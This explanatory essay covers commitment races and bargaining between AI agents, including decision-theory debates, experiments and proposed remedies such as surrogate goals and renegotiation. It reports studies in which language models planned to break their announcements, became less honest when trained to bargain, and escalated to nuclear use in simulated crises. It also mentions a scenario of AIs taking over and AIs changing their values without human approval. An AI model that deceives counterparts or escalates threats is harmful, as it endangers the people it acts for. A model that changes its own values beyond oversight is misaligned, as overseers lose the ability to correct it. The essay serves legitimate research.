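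The essay *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a way for agents to handle possibilities they had never thought of. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility that its early beliefs left out, it revises those beliefs to include it and asks which policy would have looked best under the revised beliefs. For example, suppose an AI had bound itself to the Nash bargaining solution without having heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It could reconsider when it met a reasonable agent that used the latter. But these agents don't abandon their policies whenever they learn a new fact.

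This would prevent some of the worst mistakes, but the agent must still decide how much weight to give the new possibility. Agents that weigh it differently may still clash, and an opponent could exploit this openness as it could any other exception.

### Is there a decision theory that solves this?

Wei Dai, who proposed the first version of updateless decision theory, is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in principle. In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, he wrote that he had been thinking about the problem off and on since 2009 without making much progress, and that others who had worked on it seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general theory, even an informal one.

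Dai also thought the answer might be quite different from Yudkowsky's picture. Agents might try to win commitment races by being as clever as possible, making the best commitments they can think of in a short time while limiting the damage from their mistakes. Or there might be a messy mixture of racing, trading and cooperation. He didn't want readers to think that researchers already knew what an ideal agent should do and only had to get AIs to do it.

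Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution must have and ruling out proposals that lacked them, but had not claimed to have derived a solution. This position is more modest than his remark that only agents who act like idiots get into commitment races, though he remained confident that a sane answer exists.

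Kokotajlo suggested looking beyond simple decision theories. Perhaps no simple rule would do as well as a wise person with time to think, good tools and a secure place to work. Alternatively, an ordinary utility maximizer could be constrained not to do anything it recognizes as letting itself be exploited. An opponent might then search for kinds of exploitation that the agent doesn't recognize. Kokotajlo thought the agent could defend itself fairly well by treating the results of any such search as exploitation too, unless the opponent was much more intelligent or was secretly simulating it.

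DiGiovanni doubted that this constraint would be enough, because potential exploiters could adopt similar constraints against settling for a fair share. Kokotajlo replied that an agent could adopt the constraint without assuming that its opponents would respond sensibly. But he agreed that the constraint might do more harm than good if enough opponents were already committed to hurting anyone who refused.

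### Will capable agents expect refusal?

Yudkowsky's optimism goes back to the Prisoner's Dilemma. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew everything relevant about each other had to defect, and he looked for a theory under which they could cooperate. He recommends being just as suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first in the Ultimatum game must get $9.

A commenter thought the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma was weaker than it looked. In that game, both players have the same options and payoffs, so mutual cooperation is an obvious choice. Many bargaining games lack this symmetry, and more than one outcome may seem fair. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player could submit a program that accepts only a lottery that usually favours that player and leaves the other only slightly better off than mutual defection would. Agents in a commitment race also don't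 know everything relevant about each other when they choose their policies.

If capable agents all reasoned in nearly the same way, an agent could treat its own decision as good evidence of what the others would do. An agent that decided to commit before thinking would have to expect its opponents to do the same, and could see that they would probably clash. Dai recalled someone making a similar point in a 2009 discussion, about agents that try to gain an advantage by using less computing power. This reasoning might offer a way out of the race, but he thought it would be a very difficult basis for deciding how long an AI should think.

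This would work only if the agents reasoned very similarly. DiGiovanni points out that two agents may accept the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other or simplify their calculations differently. They may also have different information. He thinks it is more realistic to expect several groups of rational agents, whose members can predict each other but not agents outside their group.

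B's past behaviour may not be a reliable guide to what it will do now, even if it has always settled for half. B's earlier decisions depended on what it believed about other agents at the time, and those beliefs may have changed. The earlier disputes may also have mattered much less, or taken place where someone could enforce an agreement. DiGiovanni sees no obvious way for A to extrapolate from them to a conflict with far more at stake.

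Soto accepts that superintelligent agents will probably solve many problems that seem impossible to us, but this one may not get easier as agents become more capable, because their opponents do too. Better reasoning can help agents cooperate, but it can also help each of them get a little more than its share.

Kokotajlo sees some reasons to expect agents to resist threats. He argues that an agent that understands commitment races has a strong reason to stop being a narrow consequentialist. Most agents also won't start out as narrow consequentialists unless someone builds them that way, because evolution, culture or learning will have given them some defences against exploitation. The more agents resist threats, the less anyone gains by committing to them. Bullies would waste resources and get into fights, and others might join forces against them.

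Dai was less reassured, because people often give in to threats. He mentioned governments that negotiate with terrorists and popular films whose heroes do what the villain wants. He suggested that AIs that learned from people or deferred to them might be no better at refusing. Kokotajlo agreed about AIs that defer to people, but thought AIs that learn from people could in principle surpass them. He also worried that developers might build narrow consequentialists by following standard textbooks, or that a young AI might start to reason like one and get caught in a commitment race before it learned to reason better.

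The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether capable agents will expect one another to refuse. If B is confident that A will refuse a demand for 70, B has no reason to bind itself to that demand, and A will rarely have to carry out its refusal. Yudkowsky and Samin think that sufficiently capable agents will reason their way to this expectation. DiGiovanni, Soto and Dai see no guarantee that they will, or that they will do it before making commitments they can't take back.

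## How AI systems behave when they bargain and threaten

Experiments on existing AI systems could show whether they expect one another to refuse demands. A good test would let one model bind itself to a demand, let another find out in time to respond, and leave both worse off if neither gave way. The closest existing experiments each lack at least one of these features.

### Announcements that bind nobody

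*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers many games, including Chicken, a version of Chicken with a larger penalty for crashing, and the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Players choose simultaneously in all three, so neither can make a commitment that the other sees before choosing. In another game, one player sends a message first, but the message doesn't bind the sender. Overall, the study found that models differ more in how they cooperate than in how they compete, which suggests that models from different companies won't necessarily settle for the same deals.

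Models also differ in how often they do what they announce. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models play six games in groups, for ten rounds each. In every round, a model stated its intention privately, made a public announcement, and then acted, so the researchers could distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind. When models broke their word, they had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the model's private plan. A model's honesty also depended on the game, and the same model could keep its word perfectly in one game and almost never in another.

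Some models treated announcements as binding, while others did not. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. In Chicken, this mismatch could be disastrous. If A announces that it will go straight and treats this as a promise, but B treats it as non-binding, both may go straight and crash.

Training models to bargain harder may not help. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models played buyers and sellers who each lacked some information and negotiated by text. Training a model to earn more made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the models reached an aggressive outcome that favoured the seller, rather than a compromise, and earned less in total than untrained models. This is evidence about the drawbacks of hard bargaining, not about commitments.

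### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers that could threaten each other. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

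Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7% of choices. Models sometimes backed down, but only by using less force. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

Threats seldom worked either. Payne looked at what followed 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, and after only 18% of those that reached tactical nuclear use. More often, they escalated in return. If we count any de-escalation as yielding, a threat that works a quarter of the time benefits the threatener on average only if the loss from a failure is less than a third of the gain from a success.

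The models reasoned about commitment in 62% to 85% of games, depending on the model, but their announcements were not binding and they had no other way to commit. According to the appendix, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had acted, so an announcement could build a reputation but could not pressure the other side into yielding before it acted.

Claude used its reputation most skilfully. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at moderate levels they went beyond its announcements 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt. GPT-5.2 became known for restraint, which encouraged others to escalate against it, but its behaviour changed when it faced a deadline.

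| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

*Wins exclude games between copies of the same model.*

GPT-5.2 escalated sharply as time ran out. Claude and Gemini both cited its earlier restraint shortly before it beat them. This supports DiGiovanni's warning that an agent's past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do when the stakes change. But Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the other features of those scenarios.

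Even so, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once.

Payne also concludes that credible threats can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. This conclusion rests on a single game in which Claude played a copy of itself. Each side found the other highly credible, and the game ended in seven turns. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while two copies of Gemini, which distrusted each other, reached the nuclear level on the first turn.

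The game's rules probably explain much of the aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was the other's loss, so a side that conceded lost territory, and the two had no surplus to divide and no fair deal to fall back on. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, which made escalation much safer than driving straight in a game of Chicken.

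The instructions may also have contributed, since they described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne answers the related criticism that the Cold War setting had primed the models by pointing out that each model kept its own style whichever side it played. The roles therefore don't explain the differences between models, but the setting may still explain why all three were so aggressive.

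### Models that write and read programs

A model can make a real commitment by writing a program that then plays for it. For the program to win concessions, other models have to understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this understanding by asking models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

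This accuracy is good, but an agent would need to predict better before relying on it in Chicken. Suppose driver A commits to going straight whenever it reads B's program and concludes that B will swerve, and A is right 88% of the time. A's average payoff is then −7.6, compared with 2 from a coin toss. A would have to be right about 97% of the time to do better than the coin toss by committing.

The researchers then had agents based on one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read the opponent's code while playing ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw the results and the other side's code and wrote new programs, for a total of ten stages. One group of agents had instructions only to maximize their payoff, a second to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to deceive when it helped. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and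 a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to agents that tried to exploit them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximized their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either a population of cooperative agents or a population of deceptive ones could last.

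Reading the opponent's code seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Programs inspected it most in the first stage and much less after that, when they mainly responded to the opponent's earlier moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players can cooperate this way without reading each other's code, as long as they play for many rounds.

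We can learn little about threats from the experiment. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma protects a player, whereas going straight in Chicken risks disaster. We therefore can't tell whether the agents would have written programs that tried to force others to yield, or how they would have responded to such a program.

### Agents that learn to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to bind themselves. The agents were not language models but learned by trial and error in small games. On each turn, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, they must do what they proposed, but if anyone declines, all are free to do as they like.

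This solves the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players propose to cooperate, each gains by committing, since they would otherwise both defect. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium that is better for both players than the alternatives.

During training, each agent also considered how its proposals would affect the others' willingness to commit. In the experiments, these agents learned faster and earned more than agents trained by several other methods, including learning without commitments, contracts that reward agents for cooperating, and a mediator that recommends actions. Commitments helped, often because the agents found plans that benefited all of them.

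But this device can't start a commitment race. In Chicken, A could propose to go straight while B swerves, but B could decline, and A would still be free to swerve. Nothing is binding until everyone has seen the proposals and agreed, so no agent gains by hurrying. An agent might still hold out for the plan it likes best, but it can't lock itself into doing so. The result supports giving AIs a way to make joint commitments, but it doesn't show what they would do if they could also commit alone.

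### Commitments that rule out better bargains

The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda in April 2026 that more directly addresses whether models would make unwise commitments. It focuses on commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, a user might ask a model to lock an AI agent into a demand so firmly that the agent can't later adopt a less destructive way to settle disputes.

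The researchers plan to look for two kinds of failure in what models do:

- A model makes or recommends a commitment that may rule out such an improvement, even if the user asked for it.
- A model fails to suggest or use such an improvement when it is clearly advisable.

They also plan to look for four kinds of failure in how models think:

- A model misunderstands what a safe Pareto improvement is, even after reading a definition.
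- It understands the idea but makes a clear and important mistake in reasoning about it.
- It is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.
- It makes a high-stakes decision without looking into such options, despite having good reason, enough time and the right tools.

The tests count only unambiguous mistakes, such as a wrong answer to a question with an objective answer. Turning down an improvement for a legitimate reason is not a failure. This keeps the tests from simply measuring whether models share the researchers' views on bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk also wants to avoid making models so cautious that they put off useful commitments.

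The tests are meant to become gradually more realistic, starting with ordinary conversations, then moving to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents, and later to richer environments, including Payne's nuclear simulation. The researchers also want to see whether simple measures, such as giving a model material on safe Pareto improvements to read, improve its behaviour.

There is little to report so far. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for the first tests and gives his rough sense of what counts as unambiguously bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on initial tests but gives no failure rates, and it says that a shortage of staff time is slowing the work. The agenda gives only the researchers' informal impression that current models reason poorly about safe Pareto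 improvements (SPIs), even when given plenty of background material.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that clear failures may appear in only a small share of high-stakes prompts, and it is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones. When a reader of the agenda asked why such tests would be relevant to far more powerful AIs, DiGiovanni answered that AI safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for dangerous ones. They do, but that doesn't show that bargaining behaviour in particular will carry over.

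### Views on decision theory

An AI's decision theory may affect whether it gives in to blackmail. The Center on Long-Term Risk, citing Cooper and colleagues, claims that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves. If so, an AI's attitudes could depend on those of the people and AIs that came before it, even if nobody deliberately locked them in.

An agent has to use its present decision theory to judge whether to adopt another. Suppose an AI follows causal decision theory and considers becoming an agent that always refuses to pay blackmailers. The change would discourage blackmailers who haven't yet predicted its behaviour, so the AI has a reason to refuse them. But the change can't affect predictions that blackmailers have already made, so the AI sees no reason to refuse those blackmailers and will go on paying them, however carefully it reasons this way.

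If Cooper and colleagues are right, there is less reason to hope that capable agents will all reason their way to refusing threats. Agents that started with different attitudes might keep them, however capable they became. But an AI's stated views may be a poor guide to its conduct. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 recognized that its opponent probably took restraint for weakness, but kept holding back.

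### Will AIs handle threats better than people do?

Kokotajlo agrees with Dai that people are bad at dealing with threats, but he points out that society mostly functions anyway. If AIs took over the world and handled threats only as well as people do, he thinks by far the most likely result is that they would talk things over, squabble, perhaps fight here and there, and eventually set up norms and a stable government. He expects AIs to do much better than people by default, but still considers the remaining risk unacceptably high.

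Dai worries that AIs will inherit human weaknesses, and notes that people give in even to empty threats, giving heaven and hell as an example. Most philosophers also seem to share the intuitions behind causal decision theory. AIs might do even worse than people do now, because future threats may be unlike anything in human history, a concern Kokotajlo shares.

Dai sees two ways to improve the situation. In his view, AI safety researchers seem to have better intuitions about these problems than most people, so they might have AIs learn from people who think like them. Philosophers might also work out how good philosophical reasoning works, so that AIs could improve on what people taught them.

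The experiments give some support to both sides. Payne's models never formally gave in, so they did not show the weakness Dai describes, but they did not handle threats well either. GPT-5.2 let its opponents gain ground in the games without a deadline, and the reasoning of all three models often referred to credibility and the danger of looking weak, much as human strategists do. Payne thinks this way of reasoning probably came from human writing. That fits Dai's view that AIs will take after the people they learn from, although they could also learn from people how to avoid wars.

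Payne had no human players for comparison, so his results don't show whether AIs are better or worse than people. He cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, but their behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. Those models are now several generations old, and Payne expects that newer versions of the models he tested may behave differently too.

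A model that starts a nuclear war in a simulation harms nobody and loses nothing it has reason to care about, so it may just be playing its assigned role. It might be more careful if the consequences were real, but it might also make more threats if it could commit itself to carrying them out, which Payne's models could not do. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that AIs will have time to develop norms and institutions, whereas the longest of these games lasted 40 turns.

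## Making failed negotiations less destructive

Two agents with incompatible demands can limit the damage without agreeing on whose demand was fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to go to war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of winning the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both avoid the fighting and neither has to lower its claim, but they must agree on the odds.

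A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Whether a deal counts as one often depends on what would have happened without it. In Chicken, the coin toss is worth 2 to each driver, but a driver who is sure the other will swerve expects 5 without the toss and turns it down. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that if both drivers are this confident, no agreement will look good to both. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem because it leaves each party at least as well off no matter how the game would otherwise have gone.

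### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is better whatever the other country does. Each commission therefore only has to choose whether to demand the desert.

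| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both sides demand the desert, they go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. Each parliament trusts its commission but can't predict what it will do.

Before the commissions choose, both parliaments can tell them to raise no army, to send only the country's leader to make any demand, and to treat the outcome where both countries demand the desert as if it were worth −3 to each. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before and should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, neither has an army to fight with, so each country actually gets 1 rather than −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before.

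Oesterheld and Conitzer call new instructions to the commissions a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the old ones. They assume only that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that the commissions play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale of the utilities. They don't assign probabilities to what the commissions will do.

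The countries gain more from the new instructions the more often they would otherwise have fought. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both commissions were certain to demand the desert, each country's payoff would rise from −3 to 1. If one commission was always going to give way, the payoffs would stay the same.

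The commissions have to treat a clash as if it were a war. If they valued it at its true payoff of 1, each would do better to demand the desert, whatever the other did. Both would then demand it and get 1, leaving a country that would otherwise have got 2 worse off. Each parliament must also make its instructions conditional on the other's. If Aliceland alone gave up its army, Bobbesia could invade and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5.

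### Surrogate goals

An agent can protect itself from extortion in a similar way, by giving threateners a harmless target. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" a year later.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and that Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and ideally she will respond just as she would to a death threat. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless sphere and Alice stays alive.

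The extortionist in the earlier example demands 10 and can do 100 units of harm while losing 1 itself. Suppose the victim gives in to either threat 80% of the time, and the extortionist loses 0.9 by making the sphere.

| Threat | Extortionist's average gain | Victim's average loss, by its original goals |
|---|---|---|
| **To do the original harm** | 7.8 | 28 |
| **To make the sphere** | 7.82 | 8 |

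The extortionist does slightly better by threatening to make the sphere, so it has a reason to switch. It has no reason to demand more, because the victim is no more willing to pay. The victim still pays just as much, but it no longer suffers when a threat fails. Even an inverter searching for what its victim dreads most could choose the sphere.

The extortionist would be indifferent between the two threats if the sphere cost it exactly as much as the original harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the agent could also become slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. The drawback is that the agent would then respond differently to someone who hadn't noticed the surrogate goal.

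Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them more attractive, Alice would face more of them. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish her for adopting it by attacking her original goals. This balance is hard to get right. The platinum sphere in his example would weigh nearly 900 kg, so Bob might find murder cheaper than making one, and the price of platinum could change with mining technology.

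Bob might also threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere, for more pressure. Baumann suggests that Alice should care more about larger spheres, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one. Another difficulty is that a death threat against Alice also puts pressure on her relatives, whereas a threat to make her sphere affects only her unless they have adopted the same surrogate goal.

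### Getting the threatener to switch

Bob will switch only if he believes that Alice really cares about the sphere. Suppose, in the numerical example, that making the sphere costs him 1 and that he thinks there is a 10% chance she is pretending and would never pay to prevent it. Threatening to make it is then worth about 6.9 to him on average, compared with 7.8 for the original threat. To make him switch, she would have to give in to sphere threats about 89% of the time instead of 80%. She would still be better off, because her average loss would be about 9 instead of 28.

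Once Alice cares about the sphere, she is reluctant to tell people about it, because telling them invites threats. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it, or building the surrogate goal into an AI from the start. If Bob doesn't believe her and threatens her life anyway, she responds as she would have without the surrogate goal, so she is no worse off.

As with the paper decoy, Yudkowsky expects an agent to discard a goal that matters only when someone threatens it. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goals, although he isn't sure how best to arrange this. A commenter on his essay suggested that the new goal be to prevent something that sometimes happens naturally and takes few resources to stop, so the agent would have a reason to guard against it even if nobody made threats.

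Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build surrogate goals into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens either to spend money on harming the model's user or to burn the same amount, and tested whether the model responded to both threats in the same way. Simply instructing the model to do so worked badly. Training it on suitable examples worked much better, as did having it detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as a threat to harm the user, and then respond to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

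The rewriting method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. However, the researchers trained GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. They also tested only the target's side, so the results don't show whether a real threatener would agree to burn money instead.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals work only if others can tell what an agent wants, which is difficult when the agent is a neural network. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check by watching how the game is played. One is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Disarmament isn't enough in the desert story, because if the countries gave up their armies but didn't change their commissions' goals, both commissions would demand the desert, and a country that would have got 2 would get 1.

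In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider token games, in which the players promise to act in the real game according to what they announce, and then announce choices that have no effect in themselves. Their example is a different version of Chicken, in which driver B can also concede. Conceding gives A 8 and B nothing, and B would never choose it alone. But the drivers can promise that B will concede and that A will then share the 8.

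| Announcements | Result in the real game | Result with the promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **A dares, B swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **A swerves, B dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if A announces "dare" and B announces "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 3. If both announce "dare", a lottery determines whether they crash or both swerve.

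Each payoff moves halfway towards 5. Rescaling utilities like this doesn't change anyone's best choice, so the drivers have no reason to dare more often, even though they know a clash is now less harmful. This is an advantage over the instructions in the desert story, which depend on the commissions treating a harmless clash as a war.

The method can't help in the earlier version of Chicken, where the winner gets 5 and the loser −1. Those payoffs add up to the highest total the drivers can reach, so neither can do better without the other doing worse. A rescaling that leaves both 5 and −1 unchanged must also leave the crash at −100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider, who buys a contract that pays out according to what the players announce. They find that, with such a buyer, a safe improvement exists in almost every game where the players' interests aren't completely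 opposed.

However, others will notice a broken promise only after the fact. An agent that expects to win everything by breaking its promise has little reason to keep it unless somebody can enforce the promise or punish the agent later.

### Renegotiation

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose a remedy for agents that act through programs and can read one another's code. Each agent keeps its original strategy and adds the following steps:

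1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, play the original strategy.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both played their original strategies.
3. If that result is wasteful, compare the two programs' proposals for something better for both.
4. If the proposals match, carry them out. Otherwise, play the original strategies.

In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their owners. The first owner gets a payoff of 3 from meeting in slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second owner's payoffs are reversed. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, they don't schedule a meeting and both owners get nothing. With renegotiation, the assistants can fall back on slot 3, which gives each owner 1.

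An agreement of this kind may leave much of the conflict unresolved. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a powerful successor. One demands a 50% say, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They might agree only that, if talks fail, each will try to take over without using such devices. He also suggests AIs could accept the result of a simulated war, and mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

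The agents may disagree about which improvement to use. In the desert story, the countries could also avoid war by letting Aliceland take the desert whenever both demand it. Aliceland would prefer this version and Bobbesia the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an agent can still benefit by accepting whichever improvement the other side wants. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé instead have each program list many results it would accept from the particular program it faces. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a result from the overlap.

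They prove that, under certain conditions, each agent gets at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each owner a payoff of 1. In Chicken, it guarantees each driver −1, the payoff for swerving while the other goes straight. A failed negotiation is therefore never worse for an agent than giving in completely.

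This guarantee would prevent catastrophic fights, but it wouldn't save many ordinary deals. If two agents are dividing 100 points and get nothing when they disagree, the worst efficient outcome for each is that the other takes all 100, so the guarantee gives them no more than disagreement would.

The guarantee stops there because a better fallback could reward stubbornness. If A agreed that both drivers would swerve after a clash, B would get 0 from clashing but −1 from giving way to a committed A. A can avoid this by accepting only fallbacks that give B −1, such as a lottery in which both swerve 99% of the time and crash 1% of the time.

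The proof depends mainly on these conditions:

- The agents choose their programs independently.
- They can read each other's programs exactly, including how each would respond to other programs.
- They are certain that nobody will treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate.
- If an agent expects to do equally well with or without renegotiation, it chooses to renegotiate.

The second condition is far beyond what anyone can do with neural networks today. The Center on Long-Term Risk also wants to know what happens when one agent can announce its commitment first. Its unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds, but the Center hasn't checked this carefully.

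### A delay before commitments bind

A protocol called Boomerang is meant to catch incompatible commitments before they take effect. Agents register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and the agent can withdraw it before then. Each agent submits its final decision in sealed form before its period ends and reveals it afterwards. Only the agent whose period ends later may make its decision depend on the other's.

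Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel, and Bob throws out his a second later because he hasn't seen hers go. A crash would give each of them −100. Bob's period ends second, so he can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. She doesn't, so he swerves and gets −20, while she gets 10. An additional rule lets him use the delay to offer a better deal, in which both stop, he publicly admits that she is braver, and he pays her 1. This gives him −1 and her 11.

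Alice gets the better result in both cases only because she registered a second earlier, so agents still have a reason to register before they have thought much. The protocol allows this first race but is meant to prevent any others. For example, nobody can end their waiting period early, because if they could, everyone would race to do so. Agents might also race to submit their sealed decisions, since submitting one quickly suggests that an agent won't back down. The protocol may need a minimum wait there too.

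The remaining race should be less dangerous, because both sides have time to notice that their commitments clash. But Bob could still refuse to withdraw, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents could also make their commitments outside the protocol, and those that expect to be slow have little reason to join it. The protocol's designer considers getting everyone to use it the hardest part.

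### Will cheaper conflicts make agents greedier?

Agents that expect a mild conflict may demand more, just as people with insurance may take more risks. In Chicken, this temptation is very strong if the drivers can count on the renegotiation guarantee. A driver who goes straight gets −1 at worst and 5 if the other swerves, while a driver who swerves gets either −1 or 0. Both drivers would therefore go straight and get −1, although the coin toss would have given them 2.

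The natural remedy is to offer the fallback only to agents that haven't raised their demands because of it. The agenda admits that the 2024 algorithm doesn't do this and so invites exploitation, but expects the repair to be straightforward. It considers two possible tests:

- **Participation independence:** The agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement.
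- **Foreknowledge independence:** The agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

An agent that demands 60% from everyone passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it not been counting on the fallback. If the other side then refuses to renegotiate, the higher demand makes a real fight more likely. Researchers disagree about whether the second test is necessary.

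Surrogate goals may solve part of this problem if the AI chooses its demands after it has acquired the surrogate goal. An AI that truly hates the sphere has a reason to avoid provoking threats to make it, but an owner who fixes the AI's demands beforehand has no such reason, because the owner knows that the sphere is harmless.

Even if an agent passes both tests, others may not examine it closely. They might take its willingness to renegotiate as weakness and bargain harder. In that case, one of the guarantee's conditions fails, and the agent might do better not to renegotiate.

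### Better than the default, but is it best?

Oesterheld himself has pointed out a gap in the justification for these proposals. Showing that a safe improvement is certain to beat the default doesn't show that it beats the other strategies an agent could choose. Aliceland might do better still by telling its commission to demand the desert every time. Alice might do better by ignoring threats to make the sphere, if she could do so without driving Bob back to death threats.

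DiGiovanni's answer is to look for changes that improve on any original strategy, as renegotiation aims to do. If Aliceland decides to always demand the desert, it can still add a fallback for the case where Bobbesia does the same. Oesterheld discusses a different answer, which is to adopt the surrogate goal as a separate decision, before making any other bargaining commitments. This needs more discipline, because an agent that knows it will adopt a surrogate goal may let that influence its other choices.

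### Commitments that rule out the remedy

If an agent locks its successor into demanding 60% whatever happens, the successor can't renegotiate. Developers might also rule out a remedy without thinking about bargaining, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible safety measure. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal.

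The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human. According to the agenda, this would add very little risk. But the AI would have to judge for itself whether a change of values really was a surrogate goal, and an AI with bad aims could misuse that freedom.

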